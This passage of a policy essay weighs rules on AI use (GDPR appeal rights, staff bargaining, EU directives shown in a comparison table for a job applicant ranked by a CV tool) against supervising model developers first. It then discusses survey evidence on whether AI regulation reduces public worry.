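Workers can also negotiate over a system before their employer introduces it. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling staff about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence, and that unions should be able to bargain over whether to use it and how it should work. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs without losing the productivity gains. The result is encouraging, but three firms are too few to show what would happen where managers and staff are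 already in conflict.

*Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (AlgoSoc, 2025) surveyed 6,961 people in six countries and found strong support for a right to complain and for involving citizens in the design of AI.

In Germany, elected staff councils must approve a company's guidelines for selecting new staff, including any that AI helps to produce. But those councils answer to current employees, not job applicants, and the employees might prefer the supermarket to promote one of them to shift manager. Applicants would need their own representatives, just as welfare claimants would on a board that oversees fraud scoring.

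The table shows what each instrument could do for the woman in two versions of her case. In one, the tool ranks women too low. In the other, it ranks everyone accurately, but she still objects that nobody read her CV.

| Instrument | The tool ranks women too low | The tool ranks accurately |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | She can probably ask a person to reconsider, and contest the result | The same |
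| Platform Work Directive | Nothing, because the supermarket is not a platform | Nothing |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing, because it does not cover discrimination | Nothing |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | It would have made her claim easier to prove | Nothing |
| Public procurement | Nothing, unless the employer is a public body | The same |
| Competition law | Perhaps a fairer tool at another employer | Perhaps an employer whose tool values different things |
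| Bargaining by staff | Better testing, if the staff ask for it | A person who reads every CV, if the staff ask for it |

Only the GDPR gives her a right of her own that doesn't depend on an error, and the Commission has proposed to weaken that right.

### The case for putting safety first

Regulators have limited money and staff, so someone who accepts that these instruments are useful could still want to make the models safe first.

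One reason is that few companies train the most capable models. A small team could supervise all of those companies, and a safeguard added to one of their models protects everybody who uses it. Nobody could inspect the millions of shops, schools and offices that use AI.

But regulators can police use without inspecting every user. Data protection authorities already oversee millions of organisations by responding to complaints and fining a few offenders heavily enough to worry the rest. This works badly when victims don't know what happened to them, as with a job applicant who never learns why she wasn't interviewed. Supervising developers doesn't solve that problem, because a developer may not know how customers use its model, as with Claude at the Pentagon. The argument for supervising developers because there are fewer of them is therefore strongest for misuse that a model can recognise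 and refuse to help with.

Some harms also can't be undone once a model is public. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. If the model then helped someone create a dangerous virus, a fine or a right of appeal would do little good. This is a very good reason to test such models before release, but it applies to a small number of powerful models and doesn't show that rules on hiring or welfare can wait. Harm from use can be permanent too. A pupil who learns little because a chatbot does her work can't repeat her childhood, and many families in the Dutch childcare scandal lost years to debt.

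The third argument is that rules on use, such as a right of appeal, fail if the system is unreliable. Suppose the benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year, its software gets 20% of them wrong, and half the people affected appeal. The office then has 1,000 appeals to hear, which would take 200 working days at five a day. If the software gets only 1% wrong, there are 50 appeals, which would take ten days.

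A right of appeal works only if the software is reasonably good, but appeals are still useful when it is. If the error rate rises later, a sudden increase in successful appeals may be the first sign, especially if caseworkers have stopped checking. Some appeals would also challenge the rules the office applies, as many did in the Netherlands, and the software's accuracy doesn't affect those.

The safety-first case is convincing for the most powerful models, where a single failure could be catastrophic. For ordinary systems such as CV tools, it mostly shows that regulators need both kinds of rule. The public seems to agree, since people in the six-country survey wanted developers to design safe systems and governments to decide what is safe, and they also wanted a right to complain. They thought that only high-risk systems should be regulated, however, which is in tension with the broad demand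 for regulation that Lima and colleagues found. Neither survey shows which rules people would give up if they had to choose.

### Whether regulation reduces worry

Even good rules might not make people less worried. In Britain, 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, but people may be bad at predicting their own feelings. To find out whether a law reduces concern, researchers would have to measure concern before and after it takes effect.

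No published study appears to have done this for an AI law. The closest evidence is Dong and colleagues' welfare experiment, in which mentioning redress made no significant difference to people's views. But the participants only read about redress, and someone who has won an appeal might feel very differently.

In 2026, the polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Social Europe reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe, where the AI Act applies. This difference might seem to show that regulation helps.

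The Act is unlikely to explain much of this gap. Its duties for high-risk systems have not started, so few Europeans can have felt their benefits. Mandate also surveyed people only once, and the gap may have been just as wide before the Act. Social Europe offers other explanations. Data centres are much less controversial in continental Europe, and the job losses that people elsewhere blame on AI have not yet happened there. Continental Europeans may also know AI better from using it, since 65% of Spaniards use a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons.

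Many continental Europeans are also undecided. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. If these answers came from the same question and are typical of the continent, only about 22% can have called AI's effects positive, and roughly six in ten of those with a definite opinion would be negative. Continental Europeans with definite opinions may be no happier about AI than Americans are, just a smaller share of the population.

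Regulation could increase worry, at least at first. An applicant who has never heard of CV ranking will learn about it when the AI Act makes employers tell her. Britain's reports on animal experiments seem to have had a similar effect. More worry would not prove that the rule had failed, since applicants can't contest a ranking they don't know about.

Because the Platform Work Directive is progressing slowly, researchers can test this properly. Italy has adopted its law, while France is still drafting one. Suppose 60% of couriers in both countries now worry that an app will unfairly close their account, and that a year later the figure is 48% in Italy and 55% in France. Worry would have fallen by 12 points in Italy and five in France, so the law's effect would be about seven points, provided that worry would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. Couriers might worry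 less without being any safer, so researchers should also count how many accounts the companies wrongly closed.
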